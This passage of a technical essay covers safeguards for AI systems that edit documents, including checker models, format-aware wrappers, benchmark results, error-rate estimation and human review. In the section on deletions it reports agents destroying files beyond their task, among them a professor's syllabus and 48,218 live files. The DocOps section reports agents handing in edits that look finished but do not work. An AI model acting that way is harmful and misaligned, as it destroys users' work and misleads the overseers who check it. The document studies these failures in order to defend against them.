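Omissions are the main problem when a model shortens a document as well as simplifying it. Society of Hospital Medicine's *Transforming Discharge Summaries Into Patient Friendly Language Format Using GPT 4* reports that rewriting cut discharge summaries from 1,520 words to 338 on average. Of 100 reviews by physicians, 18 raised safety concerns, mostly about missing information. In a later trial with 128 patients, reported in *LLM Discharge Summaries Improve Patient Activation*, GPT-4o received only key sections, such as the diagnosis and medication,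 and had to simplify them without adding or changing facts. Physicians corrected some inaccuracies but flagged no critical errors. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but limiting the task to the sections patients need is an easy precaution.

### Using a second language model as the checker

Fixed rules work on values that a program can extract, such as doses and dates. A second language model can also check claims in ordinary prose. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

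1. It splits the text into separate statements.
2. For each statement, it searches the patient's record for relevant facts, up to 50 in the largest setting.
3. A language model compares the statement with those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

In one example, a summary stated that a 77-year-old man had a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He had both, but the nurses' notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact rejected the statement. A rule that checked each fact separately would have accepted it, because only the causal link between the facts was wrong.

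The VeriFact study covered 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from summaries written by a model and by doctors. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. On the model's summaries, VeriFact agreed with the majority label for 92.7% of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with each other for 84.7%.

Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favors VeriFact. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would also tend to agree with the majority more often than with another clinician. In addition, most of the model's statements were correct, so the 92.7% is weak evidence of how well VeriFact finds wrong ones. Clinicians struggled with these too, agreeing with each other only about a third of the time where at least one of them had chosen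 "not supported".

VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only the statements the text contains. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and look for each important fact in the rewrite. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) takes this approach. Clinicians list the key facts, and a group of language models judges whether the summary contains them. This check misses any omitted fact that the clinicians didn't list.

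Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tested models as checkers before and after training them on artificial examples, and measured both misses and false alarms. Models also wrote the 840 texts used in the study, which included simplified radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes, and were often told to insert errors. Physicians graded the risk of each text, and the researchers counted moderate and high risk as unsafe.

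| Checker | Unsafe texts missed | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained | 20.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained | 15.2% | 16.9% |
| Both trained models together | 12.6% | 18.5% |

Training made GPT-4o raise fewer false alarms but miss more unsafe texts, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 84%. Its accuracy was lower on MEDEC, a separate test of finding errors in medical text, at 58.0% before training and 63.3% after. The tests differ in other ways, but errors that a model inserts on purpose may be easier to find than those it makes by accident.

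A fixed rule and a language model tend to fail for different reasons. A rule fails when its limits are wrong or data is missing, which has little to do with how the writing model reads a sentence. A second language model may misread an ambiguous order in the same way as the first. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the summaries.

Direct measurements of this overlap are scarce, but the last row of the table provides indirect evidence. If the two trained models erred independently, and the system flagged every text that either one flagged, it would miss about 3% of unsafe texts (0.208 × 0.152), but it missed 12.6%. The system may have combined their answers differently, but the gap suggests that the two models, which come from the same company and were trained on the same examples, often miss the same errors.

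For a value such as a duration, the second model's answer is more independent if the model doesn't see the edit. It extracts the number of days from the doctor's order, and a program compares that number with the one in the edit. The wrong 14 gets through only if both models make the same mistake.

### False alarms and ignored alerts

The accuracy figures from Aali and colleagues' test imply that more than half of its texts were unsafe. In a working system the share should be much lower, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are unsafe and GPT-4o performs as it did in the test. It would catch about 17 of them but also flag 136 of the 980 safe edits, so only one flag in nine would be correct.

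Prescribing software has had a similar problem for decades. Clinicians override most of the medication alerts they see, and many of those overrides are correct. In the atenolol example, the doctor also told the patient to inject one blood thinner, Lovenox, until another, warfarin, reached the right level. A rule against combining blood thinners would flag this treatment even though the combination was deliberate. But clinicians who routinely dismiss alerts will eventually dismiss an important one.

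The usual response is to rank alerts by severity, so only the serious ones interrupt the clinician and the rest go into a list. This suits fixed rules, because pharmacists can set each rule's severity in advance. Language models are worse at judging severity. In Aali and colleagues' test, the best model had an F1 score of about 0.86 when separating safe from unsafe texts, but no model exceeded 0.59 when choosing among four levels of risk. Physicians agreed well with each other on these levels, so vague levels don't fully explain the low scores.

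The 14-day course triggers no medical rule, so severity ranking wouldn't help with it. So a mismatch with the order should always stop the edit, even when the value looks harmless. If the order is structured data, this check should cause few false alarms.

A wrapper can also hide warnings that predate the edit, as with static analysis, but this is riskier for medicines than for code. If a doctor accepted a drug interaction for a 7-day course, the same warning deserves another look when an edit lengthens the course.

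### What only a clinician can decide

All these comparisons assume that the order is right. If the doctor typed 10 days but meant 14, the program will enforce the mistake. A range check will catch the mistake only if it is large.

Notes in a patient's record can also contradict each other. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including old errors that a later note corrected. The newest note is usually the best guess, but it may contain text copied from an older one. If the notes disagree about whether a patient still takes a blood thinner, somebody has to ask the patient or the prescriber.

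Checking a summary for omissions requires judgement because every summary leaves something out. A mild reaction to a drug ten years ago may be irrelevant to one patient's discharge instructions but essential to another's. A list of required items can cover common cases, such as allergies and medication changes, but not every detail that matters to a particular patient.

Whether plain wording is acceptable also depends on the patient. Paschali and colleagues accepted "mild enlargement" in place of an exact measurement, which is reasonable for most patients but not for one who is tracking the size of a tumour. Even with written criteria, their two radiologists often disagreed about the same rewrites (overall F1 score of 0.53, where 1 would mean full agreement). A hospital that uses such rewrites has to decide which simplifications to accept before it can tell whether a checker's alarm is false.

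## Tools that know the file format and its rules

A wrapper built for the file format can do most of the writing. The model requests a change, such as setting the duration of entry 1 to 10 days, and ordinary software carries it out. This protects content that the model might otherwise damage, including parts of the file that aren't visible on the page. But several experiments have found that models edit worse with tools than without them, or much worse with one set of tools than with another.

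### Changing one cell

An Excel workbook is a compressed folder of text files in XML, a language that labels data with tags. In the electricity example from earlier, the analyst wants to change California's January total from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477. Suppose that number is in cell B2, and cell B14 adds up the year. The XML would contain lines like these, with an invented total for the year:

```
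<c r="B2"><v>20705477</v></c>
<c r="B14"><f>SUM(B2:B13)</f><v>231480112</v></c>
```

The second line stores both the formula and its most recent result. A model that rewrites this file as text has to reproduce every other cell correctly. It also has to either work out the new total or leave the old one until a spreadsheet program recalculates it. A mistake in a tag may stop the workbook from opening.

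With a domain-aware wrapper, the model writes only this:

```
set_cell(sheet="Data", cell="B2", old=20705477, new=20075477)
```

The wrapper does the rest:

1. It parses the workbook into objects, such as sheets, cells, formulas and charts, and finds cell B2.
2. It refuses the edit if B2 holds a formula or a number other than the stated old value, or if the new value isn't a number.
3. It changes the value of B2.
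4. It recalculates B14 and every other formula that depends on B2.
5. It runs the checks for this kind of workbook and lists every difference from the original.
6. It saves the result as a new version and keeps the old one.

The old value in the request helps catch an edit aimed at the wrong cell. Hidden sheets, column widths and rules about what users may enter should stay unchanged, because the model never writes them.

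Whether they survive depends on the software. A library that supports only part of a file format may drop the rest when it saves the file. A developer can test for this by opening a few typical files with the library, saving them unchanged, and comparing them with the originals. Any content or settings lost in this test would also be lost in every edit. The comparison should include hidden content, since the unrequested change in eight of Codex's OfficeEditBench workbooks was a hidden sheet that had become visible.

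`set_cell` doesn't protect against a wrong value. If the correct value is 20,075,477, it still accepts 20,057,477, and the wrapper would then carry the wrong number into the total for the year. To catch the error, the wrapper would have to compare the new value with the approved records.

### Updating the places that depend on an edit

In code, the equivalent of recalculating a formula is an operation such as "rename symbol". If a programmer renames a function called `total` by replacing the word everywhere, this also changes unrelated variables with the same name and the word "total" in messages to users. A tool that parses the code can work out which uses refer to the function and change only those, in every file. The model supplies the new name and the tool makes the edits, so the model can't leave out a file. The tool may still miss a use that doesn't appear in the code as a name, such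 as when the program reads the function's name from a settings file.

Ordinary prose has no formulas or function calls to follow. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, use a language model to build a record of the links instead. LEDGER divides a document into sections, paragraphs, figures, tables and equations, and connects them in a graph with four kinds of link:

- An explicit reference, such as "see Figure 3". The model extracts the words that make the reference, and LEDGER checks that the figure exists.
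- An implicit dependency. The model judges whether one passage would become incomplete or ambiguous if another disappeared.
- Containment, such as a paragraph within a section. This comes directly from the document's structure.
- A related topic. LEDGER compares numerical representations of the two passages' meaning and links them if the similarity exceeds 0.7.

When a user requests an edit, LEDGER finds the target and follows links to the passages that the target relies on and those that rely on it. It gives the model as many of these as fit within about 1,500 tokens, starting with explicit references and ending with related topics. For an edit to a theorem in section 3, it would therefore retrieve the proof in section 7, even if the two share few words. After the edit, LEDGER checks for broken references, changed terms and passages whose meanings have diverged.

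Wang and colleagues tested six models on 1,900 edits. Their main measure was consistency, which rule-based programs calculated from cross-references, terminology and section numbering. Consistency averaged 76% with LEDGER and 57% when the models received the whole document. The next table shows the results of removing one part of LEDGER at a time.

| Version | Consistency | Edits that met all criteria |
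|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Without the final check | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Whole document in place of the selected passages | 68.3% | 65.4% |
| Without the links between passages | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The links contributed the most. Part of the gain is circular because the final check looks for some of the same faults that the consistency measure counts, but about three quarters of the gain remained without that check. In the comparison version, the model saw the whole document but could change only the target section, so it could not correct dependent passages elsewhere. This may explain some of that version's low score, and it is harder to rule out than the circularity.

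The paper's figure of up to 85% fewer tokens compares LEDGER with regenerating entire documents. Compared with the version that the researchers actually tested, LEDGER used 16% fewer tokens per edit (1,535 instead of 1,822).

LEDGER did worst at moving and renumbering sections, where its consistency was only 54%. The quality of its graph also depends on the model that extracts it. If that model misses that "about a week" depends on "7 days", the editing model may never receive the passage containing "about a week", and the link check won't flag it either.

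### Files that break when a model edits their XML

A Word document is a compressed folder of XML files. An agent that can run code can change it without a special operation. It can unzip the document, edit the XML and zip it up again, or it can control Word through Word's programming interface.

*WordInferBench* gave six coding agents both options and asked them to fix the formatting of one object in a real document, such as a table, heading or chart. Some agents edited the XML directly and broke the document, even though the change itself looked right. For example, XML tags often have prefixes that show which set of definitions they belong to. A library can rename these prefixes when it saves a file, while other parts of the file still use the old ones. Word may then refuse to open the document, or open it and silently discard the edit.

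The programming interface prevents most errors of that kind but introduces others. One agent, asked to turn a chart into a scatter plot, set the chart type to 74, which in Word means a scatter plot with lines and markers. The value for a plain scatter plot is −4169. Agents also misread the `LeftIndent` setting, which combines a paragraph's left indent with its hanging indent. Both settings accept a wrong number without raising an error.

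The paper gives these as examples and doesn't count how often each occurred, but they suggest how to design an operation. The model can write "scatter plot without lines" and a wrapper can look up the code −4169. The wrapper can also offer separate, clearly named settings for the two indents and calculate the combined value.

An operation that copies formatting from one object to another might help as well. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got all the formatting right in 62.9% of tasks when the instructions listed every change, and in 77.1% when they told it to match another object in the document. Three other agents also did better at matching, perhaps because a program can copy settings without translating a description into the right codes. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse at matching, at least partly because an agent that copies settings one by one can leave some out. A "copy all formatting"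 operation would remove that risk.

The agents also differed in how well they preserved the rest of the document. Opus 4.6 left the other objects unchanged 90.6% of the time, compared with 62.7% for GPT-5.5 and 55.7% for GPT-5.4. These rates count every task, so some of the failures may have been missing or unreadable files.

A wrapper should find formatting changes by comparing the settings stored in the files from before and after an edit, because looking at the page is unreliable. Given screenshots of documents before and after a formatting change, along with a checklist of 81 settings, GPT-5.5 found only 35% of the settings that had changed. It often missed differences in font or line spacing.

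### When basic tools made edits worse

In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, models wrote out complete files, so each edit could introduce errors anywhere in a file. Laban and colleagues also ran four GPT models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower with the tools, by an average of about 6 points after 20 edits, even though the tools let them replace one line and leave the rest alone.

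| Model | After 2 edits, without tools | After 2 edits, with tools | After 20 edits, without tools | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The first of the researchers' two explanations is that tool use lengthens the context, and long contexts tend to make models less accurate. Models made 7.5 to 12 tool calls per task on average, and the results of those calls stay in the context, so the models read two to five times as many tokens as they did without tools.

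The second is that DELEGATE-52 has no tasks that a short program could complete alone. Splitting a ledger by expense category, for instance, requires understanding each entry. So the models often wrote files by hand even when they could run code. GPT 4.1 did this in 75% of cases and used only code in 10%. GPT 5.4 used only code in 45%, and it lost fewer points than GPT 4.1. Writing a file by hand through a tool risks the same copying errors as writing it directly.

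For the three newest models, the gap was about as large after the first two edits as after 20, and for GPT 5.4 it shrank from 5.1 points to 3.2. So tools didn't make damage build up faster in these models. The tools may have caused problems with particular documents from the start, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

Distractor files had lowered GPT 5.4's score in the main experiment. With the tools, it opened only 16% of them but still did worse.

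Laban and colleagues warn that their wrapper was basic and that a better one might give different results. It was also generic, with no tools designed for domain objects such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients. The researchers had written parsers for all 52 domains but used them only to score the results, not to make the edits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding tools does not always help, but it provides little evidence about domain-specific operations such as `set_cell`.

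### Fixed functions compared with open code

*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrapper with document functions. Its benchmark has 210 tasks involving Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Of these, 50 require a single edit, 40 combine a few edits in one file, 60 require a long series of steps in one file, and 60 draw on several files. A task passes only if a program finds the requested changes in the output file and no damage to the protected content it checks.

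The researchers compared DocTools, a fixed set of document functions, with three wrappers that let the model write and run its own code: a simple command line and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. They tested the coding agents with and without Anthropic's written guidance on each file format. In this table, the coding agent is Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the other models.

| Model | Document functions | Command line | Coding agent | Coding agent with guidance |
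|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 41.9% | 55.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.1% | 23.3% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.5 passed almost five times as many tasks when it could write its own code as when it used fixed functions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the freedom and feedback of an open environment. A model can inspect the file, write a script for the exact change it needs, check the result and correct it. With fixed functions, it can't make a change that no function covers.

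The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the functions, because DocTools allowed only a small, fixed number of steps, while the command line allowed up to 200. Many of the tasks require long sequences of changes, so some DocTools runs may have reached the limit. GPT-5.5 scored less than six points higher than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B with DocTools, but 29 points higher on the command line, so the DocTools interface seems to have limited what the stronger model could do.

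The DocOps result also covers a broad mixture of tasks. A set of functions for four file formats will always lack some operation that users need, whereas a wrapper for medication lists may need only a dozen operations to cover nearly every request. DocOps doesn't show how well models edit when the right function exists.

DocTools used about 31,500 tokens per task, compared with 153,000 for Codex and 590,000 for Claude Code without guidance. More elaborate wrappers weren't always better. Qwen3.6-27B passed 47.6% of the tasks on the command line, but 38.6% in Claude Code and 24.8% in Codex. For smaller models, it makes sense to try the simple option first.

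Written guidance made little difference to the strongest models. With it, GPT-5.5 passed five more of the 210 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed seven fewer. Both changes may be partly due to chance. Sonnet's drop came mostly from tasks that combined a few edits, where it passed seven fewer out of 40. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes follow the prescribed procedure too rigidly and don't try another approach when it fails. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, gained about 7 points from the guidance when run in Claude Code, so the guidance is worth testing with whichever model will be used.

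### Edits that look finished

Jiang and colleagues sorted the failed DocOps tasks into three types.

The most common failure was a semantic verification gap, where an agent produced a file that looked right but didn't work as required. For example, it typed a plausible total into a cell that should have contained a formula. Agents often reread the file after editing it, but they only checked that the cell wasn't empty, not that it contained a working formula.

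In a state-tracking failure, an agent made each small edit but lost track of the whole document. After a series of changes to a PDF, old pages remained or new ones were in the wrong place.

In destructive editing, an agent makes the visible change by damaging the file's underlying structure. For example, one agent changed how a PowerPoint table looked without correctly updating the table itself, so the problem would appear only when someone tried to edit the slide.

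Agents did worst on long Excel tasks, passing an average of 5.8% across models, compared with 23.3% of long PDF tasks, even though Excel had been the easiest format for single edits. The paper suggests that this is because the parts of a workbook depend on each other. Moving a column can break formulas on another sheet, whereas moving a page in a PDF leaves the other pages intact. A wrapper with a good model of the format can update these dependent parts automatically.

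A wrapper could run checks like those in the DocOps scoring programs before accepting an edit. The Excel checks require a formula in the relevant cell and recalculate the expected total from the workbook. The PowerPoint checks require a real table with the right rows, so text boxes arranged like a table fail. The Word checks read the heading styles, and the PDF checks compare the bookmarks with the page order.

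Jiang and colleagues then had a computer science PhD student inspect 128 outputs to test the accuracy of the checking programs. The student's judgment matched the program's result on 122 (95.3%). The other six were three false passes and three false alarms. In one false pass, the agent had put the slides in the right order but also changed their dimensions, which the program didn't check. In one false alarm, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the program checked for a particular kind of page break.

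The researchers also made five damaged versions of each of 36 correct outputs. The programs caught 174 of these 180 files (96.7%), including all 72 that the researchers had deleted or made unreadable, which are easy to detect. Of the other 108, which had wrong content, broken structure or damage to protected content, the programs caught 102 (94.4%).

A list of what an edit must preserve can leave something out, as happened with the slide dimensions. A wrapper can instead compare everything outside the target before and after the edit and require an explanation for each difference. This would have caught the changed dimensions, but it raises more false alarms, because saving a file can change harmless details such as internal identifiers.

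### Limiting deletions and keeping old versions

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a message in which the agent reported that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes more of the message, in which the agent reported that it had found one incorrect page number, 485 instead of 484, and hadn't corrected it.

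The edit needed one new digit, but the agent missed it and deleted unrelated files. Baude recovered them from earlier versions kept by Dropbox. It is unclear which Claude model he was using or how a check of page numbers led to the deletion.

The most direct protection against wrong deletions is to give the agent no delete operation. Updating page numbers, for example, never requires one. If an agent needs to delete files, the wrapper can limit it to one folder. Landymore's *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* reports a user's claim that a coding agent tried to clear a project's temporary files but aimed the command at the whole drive. A wrapper that checked the location first would have blocked the command.

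That check has to follow links between folders. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* cites a Reddit post, since deleted by its poster, about a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations, in this case the originals. While clearing out an old copy, the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files.

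According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the script's safeguard protected only the linked folders themselves, not the folders inside them. Counting the files first would probably have revealed the problem, since the script deleted 55,550 files and the old copy contained only 7,332. A wrapper can set a maximum number of deletions and require a person to approve anything above it. It can also move files to a holding folder and delete them later.

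The developer couldn't restore the files because the script had also destroyed the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions. Saved versions help only if the agent can't change or delete them. A safe sequence looks like this:

1. Before the edit, the wrapper saves a snapshot in a place where the agent has no permission to write.
2. The agent works on a separate copy that contains no links to the original files.
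3. The wrapper compares the copy with the snapshot and lists every file that the agent changed, added or deleted.
4. If the checks pass, the wrapper replaces the original files. If they fail, it discards the copy.
5. The wrapper keeps the snapshot for as long as someone might still discover an error.

SWE-agent's edit command similarly discarded individual edits that introduced serious errors. When an agent makes many edits, the wrapper should save a version after each one. Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few bad round trips, so a check after every edit could catch a large loss before the next edit builds on it. The wrapper could then go back one version, which would undo the damage without losing the earlier work.

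Rollback works only for errors that someone notices. The missing syllabus was obvious within about an hour, but a mistaken 14-day course of antibiotics may look normal for weeks. By then, restoring the old version would also remove every correct edit made since. If the wrapper logs each operation with its old and new values, a person can reverse one change and keep the others. Reversing a change in the file doesn't undo its effects elsewhere, such as a pharmacy having already dispensed the tablets.

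### Choosing between operations and open code

Narrow operations make the most sense when the same few kinds of edit recur and mistakes are serious, as with prescriptions or accounting entries. Developers can test each operation thoroughly, and the model has few ways to damage anything else.

A developer can check whether the planned operations will cover enough of the work by counting how many of a hundred past requests they could complete. As with output constraints, the model also needs a way to report that no operation fits the request.

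If many of the requests fall outside the list, open code is probably the better choice, as long as the model is strong and a program can check the result. The check matters because even GPT-5.5 in Codex with guidance failed almost a third of the DocOps tasks, and many failed files in the benchmark looked complete. A system that only checks that files open correctly will let most of these errors through.

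When a model edits files by writing open-ended code, the checks should at least confirm that the file opens in the program people use, that formulas and tables are still formulas and tables, that the requested change is present, and that nothing else has changed without a reason. If nobody can write such checks, a person has to review each edit, or the system should go back to narrow operations and decline requests they don't cover.

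A wrapper can also offer both operations and code. The model uses an operation where one fits and writes code for everything else, and edits made with code have to pass stricter checks or wait for approval. DocOps didn't test this arrangement, but it lets developers see in the log which requests keep needing code and turn the common ones into new operations. In the medication record, changing a duration would be an operation from the start. Converting the whole list to a new layout is rare enough to leave to code, as long as a program confirms afterwards that every medicine, dose, frequency and duration is unchanged.

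## Combining safeguards and estimating the errors that remain

Combined safeguards still let some wrong edits through. One can estimate how many by sorting the expected errors by type, following each type through the safeguards in order, and counting the errors that remain.

### Adding up the safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. A model makes 1,000 edits, of which 940 are right and 60 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 25 damage protected content, 10 have an invalid form, and 25 put a valid but wrong value in the right place.

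1. Scope enforcement refuses 20 of the 25 edits that damage protected content. The other five do their damage inside the permitted region.
2. An output constraint rules out the 10 invalid edits. Seven of them now come out right, but three become valid wrong values.
3. A validator catches 10 of the 28 wrong values.

| Type of error | Model alone | After scope enforcement | After the constraint | After the validator |
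|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to protected content | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Invalid form | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid wrong value | 25 | 25 | 28 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 33 | 23 |

The safeguards remove 62% of the errors, leaving 23. Of these, 18 (78%) are wrong values, which made up 42% of the errors at the start. Perfect scope enforcement would prevent only five more errors, so further work should go into checking values.

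The validator also rejects some correct edits. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it rejects about 19 of the 940 correct edits, so only 10 of its 29 rejections are justified. At 10%, it would reject 94, and the people handling the rejections might start to dismiss them, as clinicians do with medication alerts.

With the 2% rate, the system accepts 951 edits and refuses 49. Of the accepted edits, 2.4% are wrong (23 of 951), compared with 6% before. The total of 23 assumes that a person finishes the 49 refused edits correctly.

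### Why multiplying catch rates misleads

In the example, scope enforcement misses 20% of the damage, the constraint misses none of the invalid edits, and the validator misses 64% of the wrong values. Multiplying these miss rates gives 0.2 × 0 × 0.64 = 0, which would mean no errors remain. The result is nonsense because each rate applies to a different type of error.

Multiplication can work when several safeguards check the same type. If W edits are wrong and safeguard i misses a share mᵢ of them, the number remaining is

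R = W × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ,

on the condition that the safeguards fail independently. This means that each one misses the same share of the errors that got past the others as it does of all errors. Suppose two validators each miss 20 of 100 errors. If they fail independently, four errors remain. If they miss the same errors, 20 remain, and the second validator has added nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this condition on checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. Together they missed 5.2%, although multiplying their miss rates predicts 1.1%. When one model missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. A set of fixed rules combined with a language model missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. But on a collection where every check missed most cases,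 rules and models shared more of their misses.

One reason safeguards miss the same errors is that some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that teams who write programs independently still make correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are difficult for every team. For example, an order for "another three days" of amoxicillin is harder for any reader to interpret correctly than one for "10 days in total".

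*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger second model may therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

The useful measure of a new safeguard is its catch rate on errors that the existing ones miss. In Yang's study, extra rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the errors that got past any group of three models.

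### Testing a safeguard with planted errors

A safeguard's catch rate is easy to measure when the tester knows where the errors are:

1. Collect edits that a person has confirmed as correct.
2. Make a copy of each and plant one known error in it, such as a missing entry or a wrong duration.
3. Run the safeguard on the copies and on the correct edits.
4. Count the planted errors it catches, separately for each type, and the correct edits it rejects.
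5. Calculate an interval for each rate.

The edits should come from many different files, since failures in DELEGATE-52 clustered in particular combinations of document and edit.

Suppose all 100 planted errors are caught. A safeguard with a true miss rate of m catches n out of n errors with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

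m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the safeguards catch all 100 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss.

When a safeguard catches some errors and misses others, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the share caught, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

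If the validator in the example had caught 10 of 28 planted errors, its catch rate would be 36%, with an interval of 21–54%. The number of remaining errors, estimated at 23, could then be from about 18 to 27. With ten times as many planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would shrink to 30–41%.

The interval accounts only for chance, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one page count, in every run. Other bugs broke a convention of their field, for example by always dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 instead of the actual number of days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate, but a test with only textbook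 bugs would have made detection look more reliable than it was.

Some changes planted as errors aren't errors. For example, one that Jiang and colleagues' checking programs missed affected only how a worksheet was displayed.

Errors from the system's own history make better test cases, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. To find the others, a person has to compare a random sample of accepted edits with the original requests. If seven of 300 sampled edits are wrong, the estimated remaining error rate is 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1–4.7%. This audit measures all the safeguards together, so it doesn't need to assume that they fail independently.

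### How many errors people catch

Many systems have a person read each edit before it takes effect. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35–45% of the wrong drafts went out unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

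If reviewers in the worked example also missed 65–75% of the errors, they would have to read 951 edits to reduce the remaining errors from 23 to between 15 and 17.

Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the statement, and the least experienced one left it in. Knowing the case probably helps, because a reviewer can then check the text against the facts as well as judge whether it sounds plausible. Omissions are harder to notice, since the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

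**Trust in the tool.** *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People develop the same kind of trust in an editing model that is usually right.

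Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, a task close to checking an edit for a wrong value. People corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work, so rejecting an edit should take no more effort than accepting it. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

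Telling reviewers that a model wrote the text may not be enough to make them read it more thoroughly. In Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners looked at code for longer when it had an AI label, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The study didn't measure how many errors they found.

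In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Models can create time pressure by producing more edits than people can read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 41% of surveyed developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company as AI came to write most of its pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to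 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure misses errors nobody has noticed.

In the projects examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the reviewed pull requests by AI agents had no recorded reviews except those from other agents. An error estimate that relies on human review should therefore start with the share of edits that people review.

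In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that a given file received any comment, which compounds to about 60% lower odds for ten more files. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. However, files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later bug fix, perhaps because very small changes give reviewers too little context. The differences were modest, and the data can't show what caused them.

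A better interface doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

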